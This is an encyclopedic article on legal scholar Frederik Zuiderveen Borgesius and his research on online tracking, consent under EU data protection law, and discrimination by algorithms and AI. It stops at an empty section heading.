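# Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius: from privacy law in Amsterdam to AI regulation at Radboud University

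## Who is Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, and how did he come to his present post?

Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius is a Dutch legal scholar and, since 2019, professor of ICT and law at Radboud University in Nijmegen. He studies how new technology affects fundamental rights, chiefly the rights to privacy and equal treatment. His first large subject was behavioural targeting, the practice of monitoring what people do online and using the data to show them individually targeted advertisements. Around 2018 he turned to discrimination by algorithms, and in 2021 he also began to write about the EU's planned AI legislation.

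His work matters to AI regulation because many of the European rules that apply to AI systems are older than any statute on AI. An employer that lets software rank job applicants must comply with non-discrimination law and data protection law as well as the newer AI Act. He has published on all three. In *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, a lecture for legal practitioners in Utrecht, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026) presented them together as the means now available against discrimination by AI.

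The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the EU's main law on the use of personal data. It allows organisations to use such data if they have a legal basis, such as the person's consent, and meet further duties, such as keeping the data secure and being open about how they use them. Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data, meaning sensitive data on matters such as ethnicity, health or religion, by banning their use unless an exception applies. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. It bans some practices and, apart from those bans, places its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment software.

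These rules can conflict. Checking whether hiring software ranks applicants of a certain ethnicity too low requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, but Article 9 in principle forbids using that information. Zuiderveen Borgesius has addressed this problem in a journal article and in a European research project on hiring.

### From Hong Kong to a doctorate in Amsterdam

According to Radboud University's *Prof. F.J. Zuiderveen Borgesius (Frederik)*, he studied at the University of Hong Kong in 2009 and completed his master of laws in 2011 at the Institute for Information Law (IViR), a research institute of the University of Amsterdam. The Amsterdam degree was a research master's, which prepares students for academic work, and he was already writing articles with fellow students during it.

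IViR defines information law broadly, as covering the production, marketing, distribution and use of information goods and services. The field therefore includes intellectual property, media law, telecommunications law, freedom of expression and privacy. His later publications show some of that breadth. CSAuthors's *Frederik J. Zuiderveen Borgesius*, an automatically generated bibliography, lists many papers on online tracking, along with others on copyright filtering and the "right to be forgotten" in search engines. It counts at least 63 papers between 2013 and 2026, but a large group of those dated late 2025 and early 2026 are older works that were added to an open archive years after they first appeared. His 2014 doctoral thesis, for example, is listed under December 2025.

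He wrote that thesis at IViR. Nico van Eijk was his supervisor and Joris van Hoboken his daily supervisor, the person who guides a doctoral candidate's work from week to week. He spent a semester of 2012 at New York University School of Law, where he took part in the Privacy Research Group. The Prins Bernhard Fonds, a Dutch foundation, contributed to the cost. In the acknowledgements, he gives particular thanks for that stay to Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher known for her work on privacy, and Solon Barocas, who later co-wrote a widely cited article on how data mining can discriminate.

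He defended the thesis, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, on 17 December 2014. In it, he argued that the law should protect people directly as well as require their consent (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014). The thesis is a legal study, but he also used economics and behavioural economics, the study of how people's actual choices differ from perfectly rational ones, to judge whether consent works in practice. Kluwer Law International published a book based on the thesis in 2015.

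Two features of his thesis help explain his later career. He counted the risk of discriminatory or manipulative practices among the main privacy problems of behavioural targeting, since a firm that holds a profile of each visitor can leave some people out of a campaign or show them something different. When he moved from privacy to discrimination a few years later, he was returning to a question he had already raised in the thesis. He also already had contacts at both universities that would later employ him. In the acknowledgements, he thanks the research group on law, science, technology and society at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the Radboud researchers Bart Jacobs, Jaap-Henk Hoepman and Merel Koning.

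### Brussels and the turn to automated decisions

After his doctorate he stayed at IViR as a postdoctoral researcher. In 2018 he moved to the Brussels group, known as LSTS, on a Marie Curie fellowship, which the EU awards to researchers who move between countries. His project was titled "How should automated profiling be regulated?" Profiling here means automatically processing data to build profiles that can be used to make decisions about people.

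According to CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, he planned to compare three sectors: online shops that charge different customers different prices, lenders that estimate whether a borrower will repay, and police forces that try to predict crime. For each, he would set out the current rules and then ask what purpose they serve. A rule on consumer credit may have an economic purpose, while a rule on policing may protect the right to a fair trial, and profiling could undermine one purpose without affecting the other. He meant to use the three cases to draw up guidelines for lawmakers.

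The work that followed seems to have covered fewer cases but broader theory. CORDIS's *How should automated profiling be regulated?* reports that he analysed how discrimination law applies to automated profiling and online price discrimination, and studied the literature on machine learning and AI. It describes no separate study of predictive policing. The reporting period formally ran from January 2018 to December 2019, but Radboud University places him in Brussels only in 2018, and by 2019 he had a chair in Nijmegen.

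In the same period, the Council of Europe published Zuiderveen Borgesius's first long study of AI, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018). The Council is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU, and the study carries the usual notice that the opinions in it are the author's own. The title page already lists him as a professor at Radboud University, and also as a researcher at IViR. An older, undated IViR biography, *Prof. F.J. Zuiderveen Borgesius*, dates the study to 2019, so it probably came out around the turn of the year, while he was changing posts.

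### A law professor among computer scientists

His position at Radboud University is unusual for a lawyer because it spans the Law Faculty, the interdisciplinary research hub iHub, and the Institute for Computing and Information Sciences (iCIS), the university's computer science institute. The older IViR biography describes the post as a professorship of law at iCIS, and Tidsskrift's *Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius*, an author's biography on a Danish journal platform, places him in that institute's Digital Security Group. This is probably why he teaches mostly in the computer science department, where his students learn the law as future builders of the systems he writes about.

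His surroundings have influenced his publications, which include papers based on measurements of what websites do, presented at computer security conferences. A 2022 paper is about sites that capture email addresses and passwords before the visitor submits a form. He also published one in 2024 on tracking and advertising on children's websites, and one in 2025 on tracking by online pharmacies in the EU, so he kept working on online tracking after he began studying discrimination.

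The iHub brings together researchers from fields including computer science, philosophy, law, linguistics, history and the behavioural sciences. It also employs software developers and designers who build prototypes. Ammodo Science Award's *Interdisciplinary Hub for Digitalization and Society*, written for a prize the group received in 2022, gives its central question as how a society can become more digital and still keep its fundamental public values. Zuiderveen Borgesius also argued for work across disciplines in his inaugural lecture, the public address with which a Dutch professor formally accepts a chair. According to Radboud University's *The law is not ready to tackle digital discrimination*, he said that Dutch law protects people too little against new forms of unfair treatment by computers, and that lawyers cannot settle the standards for such cases alone.

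Sources differ on the name of his research hub and on his university. The iHub was formerly the Interdisciplinary Hub for Security, Privacy and Data Governance, then became the Interdisciplinary Hub for Digitalization and Society, and now presents itself as Radboud University's interdisciplinary research hub on Digitalization and Society. Some profiles also predate his move to Radboud or are only partly updated. The heading of IAPP's *Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius*, on the site of an association of privacy professionals, still gives the University of Amsterdam, while the text under it gives Radboud University. He still has some connection to Amsterdam, since the older IViR biography calls him a fellow of the institute, but his chair is in Nijmegen. He still held it in May 2026, when IViR's *AI and poverty* announced a guest lecture by him, and no report of a move had surfaced by early December.

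### Co-authors

Much of his work is co-authored. The co-authors who matter most for his writing on discrimination and AI include Joost Poort, an economist and a colleague from his years at IViR, who studied online price discrimination with him, including what the public thinks of it. Janneke Gerards, a scholar of fundamental rights law at Utrecht University, wrote with him on whether the existing list of protected grounds, the characteristics on which non-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment, suits decisions by algorithms. Michael Veale, who works on technology law and policy at University College London, wrote a 2021 analysis of the European Commission's draft AI Act with him. Marvin van Bekkum, a legal researcher at Radboud University, examined with him whether the GDPR needs a new exception to let organisations use sensitive data to prevent discrimination by AI.

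The fifth, Philipp Hacker, is a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). He co-wrote *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024), which explains that field of law to readers without legal training. The guest lecture of May 2026 drew on a draft paper by Hacker and Zuiderveen Borgesius about whether the law should treat socio-economic status as a protected ground.

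### Hiring software, journals and advice to lawmakers

The largest project on discrimination that he has helped lead is FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation). Intersectional discrimination arises from a combination of characteristics, as when software treats older women worse than either older men or younger women. The project ran from 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2025 with EU funding and 13 partner organisations, according to the entry *FINDHR* on a European platform for AI research. Carlos Castillo of the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona coordinated it, and Zuiderveen Borgesius led Radboud University's work, which focused on the legal questions.

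The project was partly a response to the growing number of job applications. According to Radboud University's *New Horizon Europe project looks into discrimination in algorithmic hiring*, corporate vacancies that drew about 120 applicants in 2010 now draw more than 250, and employers use software to sort them quickly. The partners set out to develop ways to measure the risk of discrimination in such software and to produce fairer rankings. They also planned a legal analysis of the tension between data protection law and non-discrimination law over the missing ethnicity data.

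By January 2026 the project had released free toolkits for job seekers, policymakers, recruiters, software developers, and product managers and auditors. The University of Amsterdam's *Tackling discrimination in AI hiring tools* (2026) also describes interviews with affected people in seven European countries, including the Netherlands. Applicants reported feeling frustrated and powerless, and receiving automated rejections outside working hours despite strong qualifications and repeated applications. Such interviews are good evidence of how applicants experience the systems, but weaker evidence that a particular system discriminated, because a rejected applicant normally sees neither the ranking nor the competing candidates. This is one reason the measuring tools matter. His work on hiring continued after the grant ended, with a February 2026 paper on how to monitor the fairness of hiring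 systems once they are in use.

He sits on the editorial boards of three journals: the *European Data Protection Law Review*, the Dutch computer law journal *Computerrecht*, and the *Nederlands Tijdschrift voor Mensenrechten*, a Dutch human rights journal. He is also a member of the Meijers Committee, a standing group of law professors, researchers, judges and attorneys. According to Leiden University's *Melanie Fink appointed member of the Meijers Committee* (2020), the committee comments on EU proposals about justice, migration and security, and tries to do so early enough for legislators to change the text. In February 2026, for example, another member, Els De Busser, spoke for the committee at a European Parliament hearing on police access to data.

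He has also advised lawmakers in his own name. *Digital Discrimination and the Law in Europe*, CITP's announcement of a talk he gave at Princeton University in May 2023, lists his expert testimony at the Dutch and European parliaments and before committees of the Council of Europe and the United Nations. IViR repeated the list in 2026. Neither biography gives the dates or subjects of these appearances, so they don't show which of the lawmakers' decisions his advice affected.

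## What did he argue about online tracking and consent?

In his thesis, Zuiderveen Borgesius asked how European law could better protect privacy against behavioural targeting without being "unduly prescriptive". He meant without imposing unreasonable costs on society or going too far in protecting people from their own choices. In 2014 the GDPR was still a draft, and two older laws applied. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 set the general rules on personal data. Since 2009, the e-Privacy Directive has required firms to ask for consent before they place most tracking files on a visitor's device.

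### Five phases and three problems

He divided behavioural targeting into five phases: collection, storage, analysis, disclosure and targeting. First, an advertising network records which websites a person visits. The network places advertisements on thousands of sites and usually recognises a browser by a cookie, a small text file containing a unique code. It stores the records under that code and analyses them, for instance to find out which readers are likely to click on an advertisement for fishing rods. It then makes the data available to advertisers or other firms. Finally, a firm uses the resulting profile to choose what the person sees.

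The analysis does not have to be accurate about any individual. If it raises the share of people who click on an advertisement from 0.1% to 0.5%, the advertiser gains a great deal, even though 199 of every 200 people still do not click.

Zuiderveen Borgesius focused on three privacy problems. The first is the chilling effect, in which people who suspect that someone is watching may avoid reading about an illness or a political topic. The second is a lack of control, because people don't know who holds their data or what will happen to it. The third is the risk of discrimination or manipulation, for instance when a firm uses a profile to exploit someone's weaknesses. He opposed proposals to regulate only how firms use data, because chilling effects can begin with collection, even if nobody uses the data for an advertisement.

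### Why he thinks consent protects people poorly

The 1995 directive, like the GDPR, required a legal basis for processing personal data. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that tracking is not necessary to perform a contract with a website's visitor, and that the visitor's privacy generally outweighs the firm's interest in profiling. Firms therefore generally needed consent, which in his view requires an active expression of will. The EU Court of Justice later took a similar position. In *Planet49* (2019) it held that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent to cookies, and its 2023 ruling in a case about Meta, Facebook's owner, made it hard to justify personalised advertising on any legal basis except consent.

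Much then depends on whether clicking "I agree" amounts to meaningful consent. In *Behavioral Targeting, a European Legal Perspective*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2013) had already written that meaningful informed consent is rare. He explained why in the thesis and in a book chapter that drew on it, *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2015). In the chapter, he compared consent to a purchase in which the visitor hands over data instead of money, and then asked whether this market works.

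He argued that internet users know too little about online tracking. In an American survey by Lorrie Cranor and Aleecia McDonald, only 40% of respondents thought that email providers scanned messages to target advertisements, and 29% thought this would never happen. The economist George Akerlof had shown that used-car buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one, so the owners of good cars stop selling. By the same logic, websites have little reason to compete on privacy because visitors can't see which site tracks them less.

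Privacy policies are supposed to supply the missing information, but reading them takes too long. McDonald and Cranor estimated that internet users would need several weeks a year to read the policies of every site they visited. They valued that time at $781 billion for the United States, where online advertising revenue was about $21 billion in 2007. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who studied the browsing records of almost 50,000 households, found that between 0.1% and 1% opened the licence agreements for software, and even they did not stay long enough to read them.

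Even with better information, people would tend to keep the default setting, which is why marketers prefer systems that assume consent until someone objects. People also give too much weight to immediate benefits. A person may resolve to refuse tracking cookies and accept them the same evening, because a news site admits only visitors who agree. Zuiderveen Borgesius called such a barrier a "tracking wall". Habit also influences consent. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested different consent boxes on more than 80,000 people, who agreed more often when the box looked like a software licence.

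Even a person who refuses all consent has limited protection. Suppose a shop studies the purchases of thousands of customers who agreed, and learns which products women buy shortly before giving birth. It can then infer from another customer's purchases that she is pregnant, although she never consented to the study. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and individual consent cannot remove it.

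There is strong evidence that most people who click "I agree" have not made an informed choice, but weaker evidence about what they would choose if they were informed. In a national survey, 66% of American adults did not want advertisements tailored to their interests. But an industry report found that 84% of consumers would rather receive targeted advertisements than pay for content that was free at the time. Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that industry-sponsored surveys are not always clear about their methods. Much of the research he relied on was American. He also warned that different biases can push the same decision in opposite directions, and concluded that economics could not show whether behavioural targeting benefits or harms society on balance.

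### Rules that apply whatever people click

He proposed that the law combine empowering people with protecting them, and put more weight on protection than it then did. He would keep consent because people's tastes differ, lawmakers cannot list every harmful practice in advance, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights names consent as a basis for using personal data.

To empower people, he wanted plainly worded privacy policies, stricter enforcement and a real opt-in for tracking. He also wanted fewer consent requests. He argued that the e-Privacy Directive required consent even for some harmless cookies that count visitors, which wastes attention people need for more serious choices.

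Protective rules apply whether or not someone has agreed. Existing law already contained several: a firm must secure its data, may not collect an excessive amount, and may not reuse the data for any purpose it likes. Zuiderveen Borgesius wanted the law to state explicitly that consent cannot justify disproportionate data use. He also suggested more specific rules:

- a fixed limit on how long firms may store tracking data, with two days as an example;
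- a ban on using health data for behavioural targeting, even with explicit consent;
- a ban on tracking walls at public broadcasters, and possibly on all tracking for advertising on public-sector websites.

Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce than a general duty not to collect too much, as a speed limit is easier to apply than a duty to drive reasonably. But they can also cover harmless conduct or miss harmful conduct, and he admitted that drafting good prohibitions would be hard. The EU has since adopted a similar prohibition in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which forbids online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special categories of data, including health data. It applies only to platforms, so it is narrower than the ban on health data he had in mind.

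Mandatory data protection rules can be criticized as paternalistic. In 2002, the lawyer Lucas Bergkamp complained that data protection law treats individuals as needing protection and does not let them vary its rules by contract. Zuiderveen Borgesius responded using the legal scholar Péter Cserne's definition, under which a rule is paternalistic if it limits people's liberty without their consent, mainly for their own good. He conceded that mandatory data protection rules limit liberty without consent, but argued that their purpose is wider. Privacy also serves democratic society, and correcting a market in which buyers lack information is an ordinary reason to regulate. European law accepts some paternalism anyway, for example in product safety rules.

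He also argued that taking some choices away can save people time and leave them freer to make the choices they care about. In his view, nobody wants to decide personally how to purify tap water, and dozens of daily consent requests that people don't understand give them no real power.

This argument answers Bergkamp's general complaint better than it justifies each proposed ban. Missing information and harm to outsiders are reasons to regulate that don't depend on paternalism, but a rule that corrects short-sightedness does protect people from their own decisions. A ban on using health data even with explicit consent would also bind a well-informed person who is happy to trade those data for a free service. Defending that ban requires showing that such trades harm other people enough to justify it. Zuiderveen Borgesius asserted that the risks outweigh the benefits without measuring either.

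### Are data without a name personal data?

All these protections depend on what counts as personal data, because data protection law covers only personal data. Many advertising companies said that their profiles were anonymous because they knew a cookie's code but not the name of the person behind it. In *Singling out people without knowing their names*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2016) argued that a company uses personal data whenever it uses data to distinguish one person from others.

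The legal definition covers information about a person whom someone can identify "directly or indirectly", and it mentions identification numbers. A cookie's code works as such a number. The EU's national data protection authorities had jointly taken this view in opinions that do not bind courts but often influence them. Zuiderveen Borgesius also argued that the law should cover such data, because a nameless profile can still deter someone from reading about a disease, and a firm can still treat the person behind it worse. For an advertising network, a name is a poor identifier because several people may share it, while a cookie's code identifies one browser. Companies can also often add the name later. In a study from 2000, Latanya Sweeney found that the combination of date of birth, gender and postal code was unique for 87% of the US population.

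He accepted that some information used in online tracking is not personal data. A general finding that 0.2% of people who visit cycling websites click on bicycle advertisements is not personal data until a company applies it to someone. A profile from a shared computer in an internet café probably isn't personal data either, because it mixes the behaviour of many people.

Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, a Dutch legal scholar, made what Zuiderveen Borgesius considered the most detailed case against such a broad definition. One of Zwenne's objections was that companies lose a reason to replace names with codes if the law applies to coded data anyway. Zuiderveen Borgesius granted that this may be true, but replied that companies still have an incentive, because codes reduce the damage if the data leak and so help them meet their security duty. Industry lobbyists had asked for lighter rules for coded data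 as a compromise. He opposed this because the main risks do not depend on knowing a person's name.

The GDPR partly adopted his position. Its definition of personal data mentions online identifiers, and its preamble lists "singling out" as a means of identifying someone. As he predicted in 2016, the dispute has continued. Later that year, in *Breyer*, the Court of Justice ruled that a visitor's changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the people concerned.

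His argument is about what counts as identifying someone, which is a separate question from whose ability to identify them matters, the subject of that ruling. If recognising the same browser again is enough, an advertising network identifies people without help from anyone who knows their names. But if identification requires a name, the ruling might allow the network to avoid the GDPR.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding the organisation-by-organisation test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for a company that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another company could. This change, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council, would make the meaning of "identify" still more important. Another part of the package, closer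 to his own ideas, would require many websites to respect choices that users make once in their browser, much like the opt-in version of the "Do Not Track" signal that he outlined in 2013.

### Auctioning the visitor

Disclosure is the phase of behavioural targeting that is hardest to reconcile with consent, because much of it happens in automated auctions called real-time bidding. When someone opens a page, software on the page sends out a bid request, which can include the page's address, details of the device, an approximate location and an identifying code. An exchange passes the request to many potential buyers, who look up what they know about that code and bid. The winner's advertisement then appears. This takes milliseconds, and the companies that lose the auction also receive the data.

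Zuiderveen Borgesius had already pointed out in his thesis that a website owner does not know in advance who will win the ad auction, and so cannot tell visitors who will receive their data or why. He concluded that if the owner cannot give the required information, the law does not allow the practice.

He and Michael Veale developed the point in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (*German Law Journal*, 2022), where they tested the auctions against three duties in the GDPR. They concluded that only prior consent can provide a legal basis, that companies can hardly meet the duty to inform people, and that the system encourages insecure handling of data because it sends the data to so many recipients. They argued that the problem lies in the design of the auctions, so a better pop-up would not solve it.

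The industry's main answer is a shared consent system run by IAB Europe, an advertising trade association. It turns a visitor's choices into a string of characters that companies pass along with the bid request. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that the system broke the GDPR and fined IAB Europe €250,000. A Brussels court consulted the Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024 that the string is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an internet address, and that IAB Europe can share legal responsibility for it. In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds, but largely agreed with its substance and upheld the fine. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for what happens in the auctions. The rulings support the criticism of the consent system, but they don't decide whether real-time bidding can ever be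 lawful.

### Measuring what websites do

In *Leaky Forms* (2022), Asuman Senol, Gunes Acar, Mathias Humbert and Zuiderveen Borgesius tested whether websites wait for users' answers to consent requests, as legal arguments about consent assume. Their software visited the 100,000 most popular websites, typed an email address and a password into the forms it found and, without pressing "submit", recorded what the pages sent out. The researchers compared visits from the EU and the United States, desktop and mobile browsers, and different responses to consent pop-ups.

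On 1,844 websites visited from the EU and 2,950 visited from the United States, email addresses went to tracking, marketing or analytics companies before submission and without consent, so visitors had no chance to refuse. On 52 websites, outside scripts that record visitors' sessions also collected passwords, apparently by accident. An email address is useful to trackers because it stays the same across devices and after a person deletes all cookies. The affected sites were a small share, under 2% in the EU visits, and the method shows what left the browser but not what the recipients did with it. The 2025 study extended the measurements to online pharmacies, where a visit alone may reveal an illness. He had wanted to keep this kind of data out of behavioural targeting since his thesis.

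## Where does he think the law fails against discrimination by AI?

In his study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that existing law forbids much of the discrimination that AI can cause, but that victims would struggle to use that law and some unfair treatment falls outside it. He reworked the study as a journal article, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020), and made largely the same case in his Utrecht lecture of April 2026. In these works he uses "discrimination" for objectionable or illegal distinctions and "differentiation" as a neutral word for treating people differently.

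### How a system discriminates without anyone intending it

Many AI systems that make decisions about people learn from past cases and outcomes supplied by a developer. They find which characteristics go together with an outcome, such as repaying a loan. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, described several points at which bias can enter this process unnoticed.

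One source of discrimination is the training data. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications, using its earlier admission decisions as examples. The staff who made those decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias. The way data are collected can also skew them. If the police patrol an immigrant neighbourhood more heavily, they record more crime there, even if the actual level is average. A system that learns from those records will send even more officers there.

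The choice of what to predict can also lead to discrimination. An employer that wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good". Suppose it means rarely being late. If employees with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic will make them late more often, and the software will rank similar applicants lower even if they would do the job well.

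Removing ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because other data can correlate with ethnicity and act as a proxy for it. A bank's system may learn that people in a certain postcode often fail to repay. If most people there belong to one ethnic group, refusing loans by postcode harms that group. Deleting the postcode would help, but it could make the predictions less accurate, because the postcode may also contain information relevant to repayment. Some companies accept this loss of accuracy. One American firm that scores job applicants leaves out the distance between home and work because it correlates too closely with race.

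He did not conclude that AI discriminates more than people do. The medical school's program copied human decisions, so a fair comparison is with the staff it replaced. Software can also help reveal bias that had gone unnoticed.

### Is the price of a tutoring course discriminatory?

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a company announces that it will not hire people with a certain skin colour. The law allows only a few narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice looks neutral but disadvantages people with a protected characteristic, and the organisation cannot objectively justify it.

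His recurring example is Princeton Review, an American company that sold online tutoring for a university entrance exam. In 2015 journalists at ProPublica found that it charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same course, depending on the customer's postcode. Customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to get a higher price, regardless of income. The company probably did not intend this. It may have tested prices area by area and kept the higher ones where people still bought the course.

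In Utrecht, Zuiderveen Borgesius applied the test in the EU's Racial Equality Directive to this case. He had explained the same steps more fully in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2020), using an imaginary bookshop that charged customers 20% more if they lived in streets where mostly Roma lived.

To test for indirect discrimination, a court first considers whether the practice looks neutral, then whether it puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage. Pricing by postcode looks neutral, since a postcode is not an ethnicity. Paying more is a disadvantage, and the EU Court of Justice held in *CHEZ* (2015) that the disadvantage need not be serious. That case concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters six metres up in districts where many Roma lived, and at 1.70 metres elsewhere. A company cannot defend itself against a claim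 of indirect discrimination by proving that the effect was an accident.

The practice is now unlawful unless the company can justify it, which first requires a legitimate aim. Here the aim was presumably profit, and in Utrecht he expected a judge to accept that. He had been more cautious in 2020. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and in *Achbita* (2017) the court accepted an employer's wish to appear neutral to customers as a legitimate aim. But the court had never explicitly accepted profit as an aim, and it does not let governments justify discrimination by budgetary considerations alone.

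The company must also show that its pricing is proportionate. Economic research suggests that varying prices raises profits, so the method suits the aim. It is less clear that the method is necessary, because another pricing scheme might earn as much and do less harm to Asian customers. The defence is weaker if competitors charge everyone the same price. Finally, a judge must weigh the harm against the aim. A 25% price difference is worse than a 1% difference, and higher prices for groceries are worse than higher prices for caviar. A monopoly would also count against the seller.

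His answer to whether the pricing is illegal is therefore "it depends", and two judges could reasonably disagree. Princeton Review's highest price was 27% above its lowest, a large gap by these standards. But tutoring is less essential than food, and dissatisfied customers could look for another tutor.

### Vague rules and hidden discrimination

This vagueness is the first of three weaknesses that Zuiderveen Borgesius finds in non-discrimination law. An open test lets a judge consider circumstances that no lawmaker foresaw. But a company cannot be sure in advance whether its system is legal, and a victim has to risk a lawsuit without knowing how a judge will weigh the interests.

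The second weakness is that discrimination by AI often stays hidden. When a bank's website rejects a woman's loan application, she sees neither the reason nor what happened to other applicants, so she cannot tell whether the system rejects a disproportionate number of women. The bank may not know either. Under EU law, once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. But Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the claimant still has to find those facts. They are usually statistics about many customers, which she has little chance of obtaining. The company may not have them either, partly because of the GDPR's ban on using ethnicity data.

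He sees data protection law as a partial remedy. Few customers read privacy policies, but journalists, researchers and regulators can use them to find suspicious practices. The GDPR requires organisations to assess the dangers, including discrimination, before they use personal data in a risky way. He also suggested requiring systems that outsiders can audit and giving researchers better access. Another suggestion was to fund equality bodies, the public institutions that promote equal treatment, so that they can hire computer scientists.

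### The dating app Breeze

Rulings on discrimination by algorithms are still rare. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, issued one in September 2023. Its decisions resemble court judgments but are only advisory. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024) examined the 2023 decision from a legal and a technical angle in *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*.

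Breeze, a Dutch dating app, asked the Institute for advice after its users said they saw too little ethnic diversity in the profiles it suggested. No victim had complained to the Institute. The app shows each person only a few profiles a day and favours those with a high chance of a match, which it predicts from profile texts and earlier likes. Its algorithm doesn't receive photographs or data on ethnicity, so the Institute found no direct discrimination.

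The Institute did find indirect discrimination. Most of Breeze's users were white, and Breeze assumed that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity. Non-white users would then have a lower chance of a match, and the app would show them less often. The Institute accepted these assumptions and told Breeze to prevent the disadvantage. Breeze had worried that helping non-white users might count as unlawful favouritism, but the Institute replied that such a correction makes their position more equal, not privileged.

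The Institute did not examine whether Breeze could justify the disadvantage, because Breeze had not tried to. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought Breeze might have succeeded. Helping users find a match is a plausible aim, and the algorithm probably does this better than random suggestions. Breeze would find it hardest to show that no workable alternative harms non-white users less. It may therefore not have broken the law, even though the Institute told it to change its system.

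A company that wants to comply must also decide how to measure equality. It could show white and non-white users equally often on average, which computer scientists call demographic parity. But if one group tends to find a partner quickly and leave, a dating app will show its members less often without harming anyone. Comparing only people who are equally active avoids that problem, but such comparisons become unreliable as the company accounts for more factors, because each comparison group shrinks. The Institute said that an app may not amplify its users' ethnic preferences, but left unclear whether it may reproduce them.

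Whether a system seems fair can depend on the measure used, as shown by the dispute over COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Zuiderveen Borgesius described ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. The company behind COMPAS disputed that this made the system unfair. Another standard of fairness is that a given score should correspond to the same risk of reoffending in every group. Statisticians have shown that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect system cannot meet that standard and also have the same error rates for each group.

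Breeze could reduce the disadvantage without knowing anyone's ethnicity. If the app had to make every recommendation mutual, it could not show the most popular users to everybody. Less popular users might gain from this, but de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the algorithm might stop recommending some of them.

### Unfair treatment that the law allows

The third weakness is that non-discrimination law doesn't cover some unfair treatment. In his inaugural lecture, *Digitale discriminatie en differentiatie* (2023), Zuiderveen Borgesius used the term "digital differentiation" for treating people differently by computer, whether or not a protected ground is involved. He acknowledged that this is often useful and efficient, but argued that it can be unfair even when it does not affect any protected group in particular.

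His example was car insurance. Some Dutch insurers charged higher premiums to people whose house number contained a letter, such as 1A or 90L, because their data linked such addresses to more claims. A house number is not a protected ground. In 2022 the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond found that people could pay up to €200 a year more than a next-door neighbour of the same age and gender with the same car, according to *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (van Bekkum, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Zuiderveen Borgesius supervised. Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair* reported that insurers cannot always explain such differences.

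The house-number premium would be indirect discrimination if people from an ethnic minority lived at such addresses more often and the insurer could not justify the effect. Insurers generally lack the ethnicity data needed to find this out, so the second weakness makes the third harder to measure.

According to Radboud University, he also described an energy supplier that demands higher advance payments in neighbourhoods where many people pay late. This mostly affects poorer areas, and it treats residents who always pay on time as late payers. If 80% of the people in a postcode pay late, a company that refuses everyone there also refuses the 20% who pay on time. Non-discrimination law hardly covers such errors.

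### What people find fair in insurance

For *Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (2025), Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues surveyed 999 Dutch adults from an online panel to find out whether the public shares his concern. Respondents read short descriptions of ways to set a premium, such as by postcode, and rated how fair and acceptable each was on a five-point scale.

Respondents rated only two of the types of data above the midpoint for fairness: driving behaviour recorded by a device in the car, and the car's maximum speed. They rated all the others as unfair, including a person's daily step count. Respondents were more positive when customers could influence the premium, and more negative when the data used seemed illogical to them. They also objected to insurance that only certain groups can buy, such as policies for highly educated people, and to practices that make poor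 people pay more.

The survey gives good evidence that these practices are unpopular, but it doesn't settle what the law should forbid. Short descriptions don't show respondents what they might lose. For example, careful customers may have to pay more if insurers ignore a characteristic that predicts claims. People with little education were also underrepresented, at about 18% of the sample against 26% of the population. The researchers did not argue for banning every practice that people find unfair.

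*Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing* (Heidary, van der Rest and Custers, 2024) reports a separate survey of 727 Dutch consumers about 25 possible grounds for personalised online prices. Respondents' views were generally in line with current law, whereas people in the insurance survey objected to many practices that are not necessarily illegal.

### Longer lists or separate rules for each sector

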